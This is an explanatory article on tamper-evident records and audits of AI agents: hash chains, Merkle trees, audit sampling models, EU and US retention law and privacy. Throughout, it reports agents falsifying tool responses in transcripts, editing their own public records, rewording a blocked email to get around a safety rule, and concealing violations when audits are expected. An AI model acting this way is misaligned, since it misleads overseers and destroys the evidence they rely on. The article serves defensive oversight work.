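An auditor who receives a stored transcript also needs to know whether anyone has changed it since the run. OpenAI's agents falsified some tool responses in their own transcripts, and one of AISI's agents edited its public posts after a complaint. A company that expects a lawsuit has a motive to alter its logs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a tamper-evident record for such disputes and reports tests of a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code.

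The recorder intercepts each tool call and stores it as one event with eight fields. For the shop's 40-euro refund, they might look like this:

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | Refund 40 euros on order 731 |
| Policy evaluation | Which automatic rules checked the proposal, in which version, and their verdicts | Refund limit, version 3: allowed |
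| Human approval | Who approved the action, when, and what text they saw | None |
| Execution | The exact request that went to the tool | The refund request with its idempotency key |
| Effects | The return value, change of state, outside response or error | Timeout |
| Context provenance | The documents and earlier outputs behind the action, and whether it ran in testing or production | Hash of the return form; production |
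| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software, tools and packages | Three hashes |
| Delegation provenance | Which other agent asked for the action, and with what authority | None |

In the PocketOS case, a reliable approval field would have shown whether anyone approved the deletion, which Crane's accounts leave unclear. The effects field can hold either the tool's response or a comparison of the system before and after the action. An evaluator should store the two as separate entries, because the recorder preserves the tool's response whether or not it is true.

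An event that includes the effects can't be complete until the tool has responded, so the shop still has to record its intent to refund as a separate event before it sends the request.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between models and versions and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns. The model's provider may also prohibit customers from logging it. Leaving it out can make incidents harder to detect, since one of Anthropic's monitors needed the reasoning to detect the incident with the internal research model. A developer who may keep the reasoning can store it elsewhere and put only its hash in the event.

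### A chain and a tree of hashes

A hash is a short value calculated from a piece of data. The recorder uses SHA-256, a standard method that produces a 32-byte hash from an input of any size. The same data always produce the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Nobody has published a way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor who saves a file's hash can therefore check later whether the file has changed.

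Comparing hashes only works if the software always writes the same event as the same bytes. One program might store an amount as 40 and another as 40.0, and the hashes would differ although nobody had altered anything. The recorder uses a binary format with fixed rules for numbers and field order.

The recorder stores each event in two separate parts, a payload and a record. The payload holds the full content, including any personal data, and the recorder can encrypt it. The record is a small entry with a sequence number, the time, the tool's name, the hash of the payload, and the hash of the previous record, which links it to that record to form a chain.

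Suppose the shop's agent refunds all 120 euros of order 731 instead of 40, and its four actions form one batch. The hashes here are invented and only two characters long:

| Record | Payload | Hash of payload | Hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read order 731 | 5d | 00 | a1 |
| 2 | Refund 120 euros | 9c | a1 | b2 |
| 3 | Email the customer | 3f | b2 | c3 |
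| 4 | Close case R-58 | 77 | c3 | d4 |

When the batch is full, the recorder hashes the last column in pairs. The pair a1 and b2 gives e5, the pair c3 and d4 gives f6, and e5 and f6 together give 88. This structure is a Merkle tree, and 88 is its root, which depends on every record in the batch. The recorder then links the batches to each other. If *M*<sub>*t*</sub> is the root of batch *t*, *H* the hash function, and ‖ means joining two values end to end, it calculates

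*R*<sub>*t*</sub> = *H*(*M*<sub>*t*</sub> ‖ *R*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

and publishes *R*<sub>*t*</sub> on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers store. For the first batch, a row of zeros takes the place of the previous value. If somebody deletes a whole batch, the next published value no longer fits.

An employee now wants to hide the mistake by changing 120 to 40. How far the forgery gets depends on how much else the employee rewrites:

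| What the employee changes | First check that fails |
|---|---|
| Payload 2 | The payload's hash is now 2d, but record 2 contains 9c |
| Payload 2 and record 2 | Record 2 now has the hash b7, but record 3 contains b2 |
| Payload 2 and records 2 and 3 | Record 3 has a new hash, but record 4 contains c3 |
| Payload 2 and records 2, 3 and 4 | All the links fit, but the root is no longer 88, so the batch doesn't match the published value |

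If the shop kept the root only on its own server, an employee with full access could replace the root too, and no check would fail. Git links its saved versions similarly, yet AISI's agent could still rewrite its history on GitHub, because only someone who has a hash from the old chain can detect the change.

The tree lets the shop prove that one record belongs to a batch without handing over the others. For record 2, the shop gives the auditor a1 and f6. The auditor calculates b2 from the record, combines it with a1 to get e5, and combines that with f6 to get 88. For a batch of *n* events, the proof needs ⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉ hashes, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 100 events this is seven, because 2<sup>6</sup> is 64 and 2<sup>7</sup> is 128. Those seven hashes take up 224 bytes, compared with 3,200 for the hashes of all 100 records. The auditor also needs the previous published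 value, which is on the blockchain.

If the payloads are encrypted, the shop can give the auditor the keys to the events under investigation and no others. The recorder derives a key for each batch from one master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key. An auditor with some of the event keys can't derive the others from them. However, a court that orders the shop to hand over a batch key can read everything in that batch.

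Separating records from payloads could also help outside investigators like METR's, who had to estimate how much of the relevant activity OpenAI's transcripts covered. If a company handed over all its records but only some of its payloads, investigators could see how many recorded events had their payloads withheld, when each event happened and which tool the agent used.

### Cost and detection in tests

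Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the prototype mainly on artificial workloads of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tool calls. A program generated the calls from eight categories, such as file edits, database queries and approvals, and about 15% of them ran at the same time as others. The team compared five configurations, each adding one layer to the previous one. They ran each configuration 30 times to measure time and storage.

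The Agent Flight Recorder paper tested detection by editing, deleting or reordering events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The tests also included forks, which are second versions of the history that someone could show to a different auditor.

| Configuration | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits found | Deletions found | Reorderings found | Forks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
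| Plain text log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With the eight fields | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With the chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With the tree | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With published roots | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed one edit and one deletion because both affected the last event, and no later event stores its hash. The tree covers that event too.

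The 90% and 100% figures for edits apply to a forger who leaves the later hashes unchanged. A forger who recalculated the whole chain and tree would produce a second, consistent history. The fork test examined this case, and only the published roots exposed the forgery. These percentages follow almost entirely from the design, so more trials would hardly change them, but a software flaw or a stolen key could.

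The full system takes 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. A plain log already takes 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the paper's summary describes the totals as the added amounts. Either way, the added time is far too short to slow down a payment or a database query. Closing a batch takes about 30 milliseconds, including signing the publication, but a live system could do this in the background. In a small check on five real runs of a coding agent, with 38 events in all, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event.

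Publishing the roots of 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues used 100 transactions on a test network to measure how much computation each publication needs, but they assumed the fees and the price of the currency. If fees were ten times higher, the $2.30 would become $23.

Smaller batches cost more but leave events unprotected for less time. With one event per second, batches of 10 close every 10 seconds and cost $22.95 in total, while batches of 1,000 close about every 17 minutes and cost 23 cents in total. The shop's agent makes only a few tool calls per customer, so on a quiet day a batch of 100 could stay open until the evening. The shop should close batches after a fixed time as well as after a fixed number of events.

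The last test compared ways of searching for failures planted in artificial logs. A plain text search for the safety rule that had checked a destructive command returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, so its precision (the share of results that are correct) was 0.013. A text search to find whether another agent had delegated the command returned 13 matches, again with one correct, for a precision of 0.077. Searching the structured fields gave a precision of 1.0 for both questions.

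This gain comes from the eight fields, not the hashes, so a company can have it without cryptography. It would probably be smaller against a good existing logging product, because the researchers used a plain log for comparison and wrote both the failures and the queries. An auditor could also check 79 matches by hand in about an hour, so the difference matters more with thousands of runs.

### An intact record can still be incomplete

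The recorder protects the events that reach it, but Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a design goal. If the shop's agent sends an email with a command that bypasses the recorder, every hash will still match and the email will be missing. The recorder also misses automatic retries that a client library makes after the recorder has passed the call on. An operator could also suppress an event before the recorder writes it, and nothing in the finished batch would reveal this.

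Their other main limit arises when an attacker, or an agent, takes over the computer the recorder runs on. Suppose batches hold 100 events and the takeover happens just after event 250. The roots of the first two batches are already public, so nobody can alter events 1 to 200 unnoticed. Events 201 to 250 are true when the recorder writes them, but the attacker can change them before their batch closes. From event 251 onwards, the attacker can write false entries, which the recorder will hash and publish like any others.

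A published chain would have protected the record of the steps in which OpenAI's agents prepared to falsify tool responses. A later auditor could then at least have determined when the responses stopped being trustworthy.

If the attacker destroys the payloads and no other machine has a copy, the published root proves that a record existed but not what was in it, even if the hashes survive. An operator can also delay publication, and only somebody who watches for late roots will notice.

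The best evidence of completeness comes from a record that someone else writes. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* models an audited company that never invents actions but may leave some out of its own log. To support the claim that every email had a valid authorisation, the auditor needs evidence that no emails are missing from that log, such as records from a mail gateway that another team runs. If the gateway lists 41 messages and the agent's record lists 40, the auditor has at least one message to investigate. If both list 40, the auditor should still match the messages by identifier, since each list could contain one that the other lacks.

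A more technical approach is to run the recorder in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The processor can sign a statement that the program is an unmodified copy of a published version. An outsider then wouldn't have to trust the operator's claim that the recorder was switched on. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this to future work and note that someone could still steal the signing key or bypass the protected program.

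Many faults in an audit don't involve altered records. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) analyses, without an experiment, an agent that compares invoices with orders and reports exceptions. If an operator later rewrites the list of exceptions, the hashes will reveal the change with certainty. But if a supplier uses a hidden instruction in a note to stop the agent from reporting an exception, the list will be incomplete even though nobody has altered it. An outside auditor will catch this omission only with some probability, even if the auditor's own agent shares no vendor or tools with the first.

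### Cheaper ways to fix a record in time

Most companies don't need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare it with simpler arrangements according to whom the auditor has to trust:

| Method | How it works | Whom the auditor must trust | Where it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain in write-once storage | The storage refuses to change or delete what is already there | The operator | Internal audits |
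| Signed summaries | The operator or its cloud provider signs a hash of each batch | Whoever holds the signing key | Parties that accept that signer |
| Trusted timestamp | An outside authority signs the hash together with the time | The authority | Parties that agreed on the authority beforehand |
| Transparency log | An outside organisation keeps a public list that it can only extend | The organisation that runs the list | Parties that agreed on the list beforehand |
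| Public blockchain | Many independent computers store the hash | Nobody in particular, but the blockchain must stay available | Disputes without any such agreement |

The comparison comes from analysis. They did not build or time the alternatives, so they give no prices for them beyond "negligible" and "low".

For its own checks, the shop could use write-once storage under an account that neither the agent nor its developers can access. Its contract with the payment provider could name a timestamp authority, which would receive only hashes, not customers' addresses. The blockchain makes more sense for companies like OpenAI and Hugging Face, which had no reason to agree on an authority before the intrusion. Each company would still have to publish its blockchain address in advance, or an outsider couldn't tell which of two competing records was genuine.

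All of these methods have to be in place before the run. An auditor who hashes a log at 15:00 can show that nobody has changed it since then, but cannot rule out an edit at 14:30.

### One missing field

A record can be intact and list every action, and still not answer the auditor's question. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, separate what an auditor needs into five conditions:

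- Action recoverability: the record has enough detail to reconstruct each relevant action.
- Lifecycle coverage: it includes retries, blocked attempts, approvals and handovers between agents.
- Policy checkability: it has the information needed to decide whether the agent followed a rule.
- Responsibility attribution: it connects each action to everyone who caused it, from the tool back to the person who gave the task.
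- Evidence integrity: nobody can have altered it unnoticed.

The paper gives the example of an agent that emails customer data. The log shows a database query and a sent email, both in full. It doesn't show that a safety rule blocked the agent's first email, that the agent reworded the message, or that a person approved the second version. Without those steps, the auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or worked around the rule.

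The paper's most useful result concerns rules that a program can check. If any field needed to check a rule is missing from every step that could have supplied it, the answer is "undecidable", however many events the log contains. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for every refund, but its log has no field for approvals. An auditor could not check compliance with that rule even with a million logged refunds. Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result, but the shop can easily apply it before the first run by listing the fields that an auditor would need to check each rule.

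The result is slightly too strict for rules with conditions. If the shop requires approval only for refunds above 100 euros, a refund of 40 euros complies whether or not the log records approvals. The required fields must therefore depend on the particular action. An auditor who requires the same fields for every action will mark some decidable cases as undecidable.

Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of a record from 0 to 3:

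| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; anyone with access can change entries without detection |
| 1 | Append-only; nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them |
| 2 | Hash-chained; changing an entry breaks the links after it |
| 3 | Signed; outsiders can verify entries or batches without relying on the original system |

A higher level doesn't always give more protection, because level 1 prevents changes and level 2 detects them. For example, someone could delete the last hour of entries from a hash chain on an ordinary disk, which append-only storage would prevent. Protection also varies within level 3, where a company that holds its own signing key can sign a rewritten history as easily as the original. An auditor should therefore ask who holds the key and whether an outsider received an earlier hash, as well as which level the record meets.

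Nian and colleagues tested a level 3 recorder called Aegis, which checks each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 23.1 milliseconds or more for the slowest 1%. The median is about 170 times the Flight Recorder's 48 microseconds, but it includes sending the call over a network connection, classifying it and applying the rules, which the Flight Recorder's figure does not. Both delays are short compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had selected and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which agent had made a call, but not the whole chain of agents and people behind it.

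They also investigated what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. Their method slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that someone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a shared document. With four to six agents, the method identified the right author for 82% to 87% of the tokens. After the researchers removed every mention of the agents' identities, the method scored only 21.5% to 24.5% on a measure of attribution by agent, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the result is impressive only if scoring well on the measure is harder than picking the right agent. The other methods' low scores suggest that it is.

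This helps only if the developer added the bias before the run, and it identifies who wrote a text. It can't show whether a refund went through, whether the agent followed a rule, or whether someone altered a record. Nian and colleagues say it is no substitute for good logs.

Their evidence that existing agents lack the basics is weaker. An automated scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. These findings indicate possible security flaws but don't measure whether an auditor could reconstruct a run. The raw counts also need checking, because when the researchers scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the same tool, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms. The researchers developed all three tools they tested and did not audit any one system from start to finish, so independent tests would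 be valuable.

### When random audits deter violations

Even a well-kept record is too long to check in full, so evaluators usually sample it. Whether sampling discourages an agent from breaking rules depends partly on what the agent can do to the evidence. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, study this with an economic model.

The argument for rare audits starts from the standard theory of law enforcement, in which a penalty deters a violation if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. A higher penalty can therefore make up for rarer inspections. This has limits with people, because nobody can pay more than they own and people can refuse to take part. The provider of an AI agent writes the objective that the agent learns in training, including the size of the penalties, so those limits largely disappear and rare audits could be enough.

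Concealment changes this. A simplified version of the argument needs five quantities: the gain from a violation *G*, the chance of an audit *a*, the penalty *S*, the cost of concealment *c*, and the chance *s* that usable evidence survives it. If an audit always catches an open violation, the agent can expect

*G* − *aS* from violating openly, and *G* − *c* − *asS* from violating and hiding it.

It obeys the rule if both are below zero. With invented values of *G* = 10, *c* = 4 and *S* = 1,000, the expected results are:

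| Chance of an audit | Open violation | Hidden, with all evidence erased (*s* = 0) | Hidden, with a 1 in 10 chance that evidence survives (*s* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 8 | 6 | 5.8 |
| 2% | −10 | 6 | 4 |
| 8% | −70 | 6 | −2 |

At an audit rate of 0.2%, the agent does best by violating openly. At 2%, it no longer gains from an open violation but does gain from a hidden one, so the extra audits lead it to hide violations instead of obeying. If the agent can erase everything, it gains from hidden violations at any audit rate and with any penalty, because neither *a* nor *S* affects the 6. If evidence survives one time in ten, auditing 8% of actions is enough to deter violations, as is auditing 0.8% with a penalty ten times as large.

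Gans and Holden reach the same conclusions for agents that differ from one another. Rare audits deter all of them if the evidence survives concealment and the agents can't learn in advance which actions will be audited. If agents can erase the evidence, the provider has to reduce the gain from violations or make concealment harder. More auditing deters some agents, and those that still break the rules hide it better. So an evaluator who doubles the audits and finds half as many violations can't tell from this alone whether agents are breaking the rules less often. Records the agents can't reach could help answer that.

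Giving an agent credit for stopping can reduce what it gains from a violation. In AISI's misconfigured tasks, for example, an agent would have gained less from a violation if it could have earned part of the score by truthfully reporting that the task seemed impossible.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The agent has to understand the rules for audits and scoring, and weigh the gain against the expected penalty. The penalty must also shape what the agent does after training. A very large penalty that almost never occurs in training may teach a model little, even if it has the same expected value in the formula as a small, frequent one. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that the finding that audits can increase concealment is a theoretical prediction, and nobody has measured the effect in an experiment.

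Gans and Holden apply the model to the intrusion into Hugging Face. They trace the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer to the benchmark's published description. They also argue that the agents behaved differently because they expected a check, largely by trying to conceal what they did. This fits the model's prediction, but it is a single case that the researchers explained after the event.

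In the model, publishing the roots raises *s* for events that the recorder has already stored, but an agent can still conceal what it does by bypassing the recorder. An evaluator can get the most from the published roots by waiting until a batch's root is public and then choosing at random which of its events to audit. By then neither the agent nor the operator can rewrite the chosen events unnoticed, and neither could have known which ones to prepare. The operator must then produce the payloads within a fixed time. If it can't, the evaluator should count the audit as failed, since otherwise losing a payload would be the easiest way to hide a violation.

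## How long logs must be kept, and what the law asks of them

Hashes can show whether anyone has changed a record, but only while the record is kept. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal rules on keeping AI systems' logs. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it at work. If the shop bought its support agent from a software company, that company is the provider and the shop is the deployer.

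The logging rules cover only high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or identifying people by their faces. Annex I lists product laws, and AI that serves as a safety component in a product they cover, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk. The shop's support agent would probably fall under neither annex, so these rules wouldn't require the shop to keep logs. An agent that sorted job applications for the shop would probably fall under Annex III.

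### Four duties in the AI Act

| Article | Whom it binds | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, through the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months | The same dates |
| 26(6) | Deployers | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months | The same dates |
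| 73 | Providers of high-risk systems on the EU market | Report serious incidents, and inform the authorities before an investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later findings | 2 August 2026 |

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires the log to cover events that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and supervise it in use. The article lists specific fields, such as the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't mention tool calls or their effects, so a provider could plausibly comply with a log that leaves the outcome of every action unknown.

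Article 19, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, and the matching rule for deployers require companies to keep logs for at least six months, while Article 12 sets no retention period. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different one. The six-month rules cover only logs the company controls, which would exclude the outside mail service's delivery log in the shop's case.

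The first three duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 73 of the Act was not postponed, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives August 2026 as its starting date. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, so it is unclear whether anyone has to report an incident under Article 73 before December 2027.

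Once it binds a provider, the European Commission's *Article 73* allows at most 15 days for a report, 10 if somebody died, and two for the most widespread cases. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate and correct the fault without delay, but must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect later evaluation of the causes. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the Commission's draft guidance more broadly, as covering such changes at any time during the investigation. Either way, the provider must give notice but needn't wait for permission. If an agent is deleting customer records, the provider can save its prompts, settings and model version, inform the authorities, and change the system the same afternoon.

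These duties would probably not have covered the test runs at AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic, even if they had all applied by then. Attacking a simulated network is not a use listed in Annex III, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Testing in real-world conditions is not excluded, but the term refers to planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, so a simulated exercise that reaches the internet by mistake doesn't obviously qualify. Article 55(1)(c), which Freshfields, another law firm, distinguishes from Article 73, is more relevant to these companies. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but it sets no retention period for logs.

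The 2026 amendment also lets the AI Office order a company to keep all data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. This power covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines. An order could preserve far more than the six-month rule does, but only if it arrives before the company deletes the logs. The AI Office can impose fines for five years after an infringement, so a company that deletes its logs after six months may leave both itself and the Office without evidence for most of that period.

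### Six months against real delays

The incident of January 2026 that Anthropic found in August shows that keeping logs for six months can be too short. At least 182 days (31 January to 1 August) and at most 242 days (1 January to 31 August) passed between the run and its discovery. A log deleted six months after the run would have been gone by 31 July at the latest, so Anthropic could find the incident only because it had kept the transcript for longer.

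| Incident | Time until the operator identified it | Log kept 90 days | Log kept six months | Log kept 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test runs, July | Less than four days | Available | Available | Available |
| Anthropic's incidents from April, found in July | 84 to 114 days | Depends on the exact dates | Available | Available |
| Anthropic's incident from January, found in August | 182 to 242 days | Gone | Gone | Available |

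The US law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to pick one important agent workflow and try to reconstruct it from records alone. The questions include which instructions and credentials the agent had, whom it contacted, which records someone could edit, and which would still exist after 90 days. This is a good exercise, but judging by the table, it also seems worth checking which records would still exist after eight months.

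Suppliers may delete evidence such as Railway's daily backups and Stripe's idempotency keys within days. Model providers set their own retention periods for prompts and outputs, and these periods can differ between products and contracts. An auditor should record the period that applied on the day of the run. A deployer that exports every transcript when the run ends doesn't have to rely on the provider's copy.

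### When a US court can penalise a lost log

In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what happens when a party loses electronic evidence, but it sets no retention period. Robinson explains that agent logs may fall under a duty to preserve once a company can reasonably anticipate litigation, which may be well before anyone sues. In the PocketOS case, Crane had contacted lawyers by the day after the deletion, so the companies involved had reason to expect a claim from then on.

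The rule applies if a party should have preserved the information, failed to take reasonable steps, and nobody can restore it or replace it from another source. Suppose the shop deletes its agent's logs after 30 days and a customer's lawyer complains about a wrongful charge:

| What happened to the log | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| The shop deleted it on schedule, before it had reason to expect a lawsuit | None, because there was no duty to preserve it |
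| The shop deleted it after the complaint, but the payment provider has the same records | None, because the information is replaceable |
| The shop forgot to stop the scheduled deletion, and no other copy exists | If the loss harmed the customer's case, the court may order measures to make up for it |
| An employee deleted it to keep it from the customer | If the court finds that the shop intended this, it may impose the most serious sanctions |

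The most serious sanctions a court can impose include telling the jury to presume that the lost log was unfavourable to the shop and deciding the case against the shop. Even gross carelessness isn't enough for these. Robinson adds that a log's existence doesn't automatically make it available to the other side, since a court also considers its relevance, the cost of producing it and who controls it.

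It is less clear how a court would treat a log that the company's own agent deleted. The rule refers to the party's intent, and nobody at the company may have known about the deletion. The court could still ask whether the company took reasonable steps, given that it let the agent write to the log.

Lowenstein Sandler sees this as a wider problem, because investigators ordinarily treat logs, messages and repository histories as traces of the conduct they are examining. AISI's agent edited its own public activity after somebody challenged it, so it had also helped to shape the record. The firm advises companies to consider whether an agent needs write access to any system that may later serve as evidence and, where it does, to keep an independent log that nobody can change.

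Courts already have rules about intent because people alter records too. But an employee usually alters them after learning of a dispute, while an agent may do it within minutes, as an ordinary step in its task. By the time a duty to preserve arises, the original may already be gone, and keeping the edited version for ten years would not recover it.

### What an investigator needs to find the cause

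A transcript can show what an agent requested without explaining why things went wrong. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt investigation methods from fields such as aviation. They look for causes in the system (including its training data, standing instructions and harness), in its context (the task, tools and information), and in the agent's errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. To test these explanations, they want developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools, and to give them to investigators on request.

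One of their examples is a support agent that normally looks up a customer's orders before giving advice. When the agent has made too many requests, the order system sometimes refuses more, and the agent then gives generic advice. An investigator with only the conversation might blame the model. The activity log would show the refused requests, and the tool's documentation would show the limit. In another example, a programming agent fails to fix a bug because its harness doesn't pass on all the error messages. Here the investigator needs documentation of the harness.

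No single company is likely to hold all of this. The shop can keep its agent's activity log and each tool's version, description and permissions on the day of the run. Usually only the developer can document the model's training or keep an old version running for resampling. Even the record of the model's reasoning may be incomplete outside the developer's company. Lowenstein Sandler notes that AISI had only summaries of the models' reasoning, which AISI warned may be less faithful than the reasoning itself.

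Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases rarely contain such material, because companies report voluntarily and the most useful records are often sensitive. A developer can still keep an agent's reasoning or browser history for investigators without making it public.

### A draft format for agent logs

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agent logs. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can submit to the IETF, and not a standard. The "Standards Track" label on its first page describes the author's aim. The current version, dated 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027, and under IETF rules it should be cited only as work in progress.

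Sharif's March version allowed a company to write every record after the action, so the records couldn't prove that a policy check came first. The August version fixes this by requiring a record of the authorisation before a high-risk system changes outside data, moves money or delegates work to another agent, and another record of the outcome afterwards. The draft also recommends that a separate component write the records, except for agents at the two lowest of its five levels of trust.

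Each record has one of five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated. None of them means "unknown". The shop's unconfirmed email would be recorded as a "timeout", which means that no response arrived in time but doesn't show whether the email was sent. An auditor would have to record later findings separately.

The draft is less reliable on the law. It attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12, which contains no retention period, and still gives August 2026 as the starting date for the logging rules. Its compliance checklist presents the special fields for biometric identification as if they applied to every high-risk system. Sharif writes that the Act doesn't require companies to retain personal data, but a biometric system must be able to log the input that led to a match, which could be a photograph of a face. The draft's format would store only a hash of that photograph.

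Sharif recommends keeping records of high-risk systems for 12 months and those of other systems for six. By the draft's estimate, an agent that produces 10,000 records a day needs 3.6 to 7.2 GB of storage a year before compression. Storage costs are therefore no reason to delete such records early, although full transcripts would take more space.

The IETF also hosts drafts that compete with this one. One describes an architecture that links a user's intent to the agent's authorisation and actions across several systems. In another, AGTP-LOG (IETF, 2026), the platform that runs the log signs each statement, so an agent can't forge its own history. A company that needs a log today can borrow ideas from all these drafts, but it shouldn't tell an auditor that its log "meets the IETF standard", because there isn't one yet.

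### What privacy costs an auditor

A transcript can be as sensitive as the systems the agent used. The transcript of the PocketOS deletion may contain a working token, and transcripts from Anthropic's agents may include personal data they took from outside companies. Keeping such a transcript can create another copy of stolen data. System prompts and tool settings may also reveal trade secrets.

The AI Act doesn't override data protection law, as the amended Article 2(7) confirms. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must not keep personal data longer than it needs to, and people can ask it to erase their data. Exceptions cover data the company needs to meet a legal obligation or defend itself against a claim. The shop's agent is probably not high-risk, so the shop can't use the six-month rule to justify keeping the logs and needs another reason.

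Redaction removes sensitive details from the stored copy. Removing the secret values of credentials loses almost no evidence an auditor would use, but removing customers' details loses more. If the shop blanks out both the address on the form and the one in the database, nobody can check whether they matched. If it replaces each address with a hash instead, an auditor can still check for a match, but can't tell whether a mismatch was a spelling mistake or another customer's address.

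Hashes also offer less protection when there are only a few possible values. Anyone can hash "Yes" and "No" and see which one matches customer 4502's newsletter setting. Sharif's draft relies on ordinary hashes for inputs and outputs. Including a secret key in the calculation would prevent outsiders from testing guesses, but the shop would have to keep the key safe for as long as an auditor might need to compare values.

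A company can encrypt the full transcript and store it separately from the everyday log, much as the Agent Flight Recorder separates payloads from records. Sharif's draft requires companies that retain raw data to separate it in a similar way. The auditor can recover everything, but only if the key hasn't been lost. Searching is also harder, because the company must decrypt its transcripts before it can run a filter like Anthropic's over them.

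Limiting access leaves the evidence intact and readable, but fewer people can notice something unexpected. It also makes outside auditors dependent on whoever selects the files, as METR's investigators found when OpenAI's first selections covered only part of the relevant activity. A fair compromise is to give outsiders a full list of runs, with personal data removed, and let them choose which transcripts to read in full under supervision. The company should log who opens each transcript, since its staff could also misuse the data.

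Deletion dates offer the best protection against a future leak and cost an auditor the most. After the date, a claim that the transcript could have settled may remain undecided forever. It therefore makes sense to delete different material at different times. An invented schedule for the shop could look like this:

| Material | How long the shop keeps it | What an auditor can still do afterwards |
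|---|---|---|
| Secret values of credentials | Not at all | Identify each credential by its identifier |
| Full transcripts, encrypted | 12 months | See which actions the agent took, but not what it read or wrote |
| Times, tools, record numbers and outcomes | Three years | Consult only the affected systems' own records |
| List of deletions, with dates and reasons | Three years | Nothing, unless someone kept a copy |

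Keeping logs for twelve months would cover a delay as long as the one in Anthropic's January case and leave about four months to investigate. The list of deletions lets an auditor tell a routine deletion from an accidental loss or an attempt to hide something.

If a customer asks the shop to erase her data earlier, then under Sharif's draft a "tombstone" replaces the record, keeping the record's identifier and time but not its content. The tombstone's outcome is always "success", even if the original action failed, so an auditor who counts successful actions must leave tombstones out.

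The shop also needs one named person who can suspend scheduled deletion for the affected runs as soon as the shop learns of an incident, a likely lawsuit or an order from an authority. The shop should ask its suppliers that same day to preserve their records. The named person should also set a date to review the suspension so that the data aren't kept indefinitely.
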